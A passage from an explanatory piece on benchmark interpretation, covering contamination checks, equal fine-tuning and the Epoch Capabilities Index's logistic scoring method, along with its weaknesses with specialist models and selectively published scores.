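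λ × (sum of scores) / (1 − λ² + kλ²)

With all four scores, the sum is 0.4 and the estimate is 0.32 / 2.92 = 0.11. This is much closer to the truth than 1.28, but still too high. Without the drawing score, the sum is −1.2 and the estimate is −0.96 / 2.28 = −0.42. Someone who suspects targeted training in one domain should therefore leave that domain's score out of the estimate.

A large gap between a model's two scores is a warning that the higher one may not reflect general capability. Among ordinary models in this example, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a gap of 2 points or more would occur less than 2% of the time. However, it is hard to know which domains are unrelated to a model's training. Epoch AI raises this problem with its own proposal to test models on something unusual, because outsiders don't know what is unusual for a model whose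 training data is secret.

Questions written after a model's release can't have been in its training data, so they are a good test for contamination. They don't show whether the model has practised the test's format, so some should test the same skill in a different way. For SVG, the model could edit an existing file, draw on a canvas of unusual proportions or use another drawing language. Castillo applied the same idea to a single famous request, using a grid of animals and vehicles.

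If a developer lists its training sources, readers can check whether the test came from one of them. *SVGenius* and SVGen, for example, share an icon collection. It is even more useful if the developer reports how it searched for overlap. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. It used the full text of each task and item because a summary of a long request could leave out the part that overlaps. Such a search can find copied items, but it is little help in judging how much the model practised similar ones.

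**Equal fine-tuning** is the most informative check for models with public parameters, but it also takes the most compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU-hours to prepare 56 models. Afterward, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and as many as 21, so the check can change which model a developer would choose to build on.

The corrected ranking, however, shows which model would be best after training, and this matters to someone planning to make a specialist. Someone who wants to use a model today needs the original ranking, which uses each model's score as released, including any benefit from the developer's preparation.

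### Reading a composite index

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, which protects against relying too much on any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on about 40. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In the form given in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the formula is

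predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting program finds the values that best match all the known scores, and Epoch AI then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Because the formula gives each model only one capability value, it fits a specialist badly. Suppose four benchmarks all have D = 140 and α = 0.1. A specialist scores 88% on the benchmark in its own domain, the score predicted for a capability of 160, and 27% on each of the others, the score predicted for 130. The capability value that minimizes squared error is about 137, which predicts 42% on every benchmark. This is 46 points too low in the specialist's own domain and 15 points too high elsewhere.

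Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its domain, so a low score is no reason to reject a drawing model. A score can also be too high if the developer has optimised the model for the benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the capability gap between open and closed models could be larger than the gap in their scores.

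Domain-specific versions of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) partly show how a model's capability varies by domain. They keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculate the model's capability using only its scores in one domain. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. These versions can't show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at coding, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

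An index can support the claim that one model is ahead of another, but it is weaker evidence that the lead is twice as large as some other lead. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in score from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, much as with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 115 to 130.

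*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* says that Epoch AI gives priority to frontier models, so small models are more likely to be missing scores. A general ECI requires only four benchmarks, so if a developer has published only favourable results and nobody else has tested the model, its ECI could rest on a handful of flattering scores. The index also leaves out rankings based on head-to-head votes, such as WebDev Arena, because it needs scores between 0 and 1. People's preferences are often the best evidence for drawings and layouts, so readers have to look for those comparisons separately.
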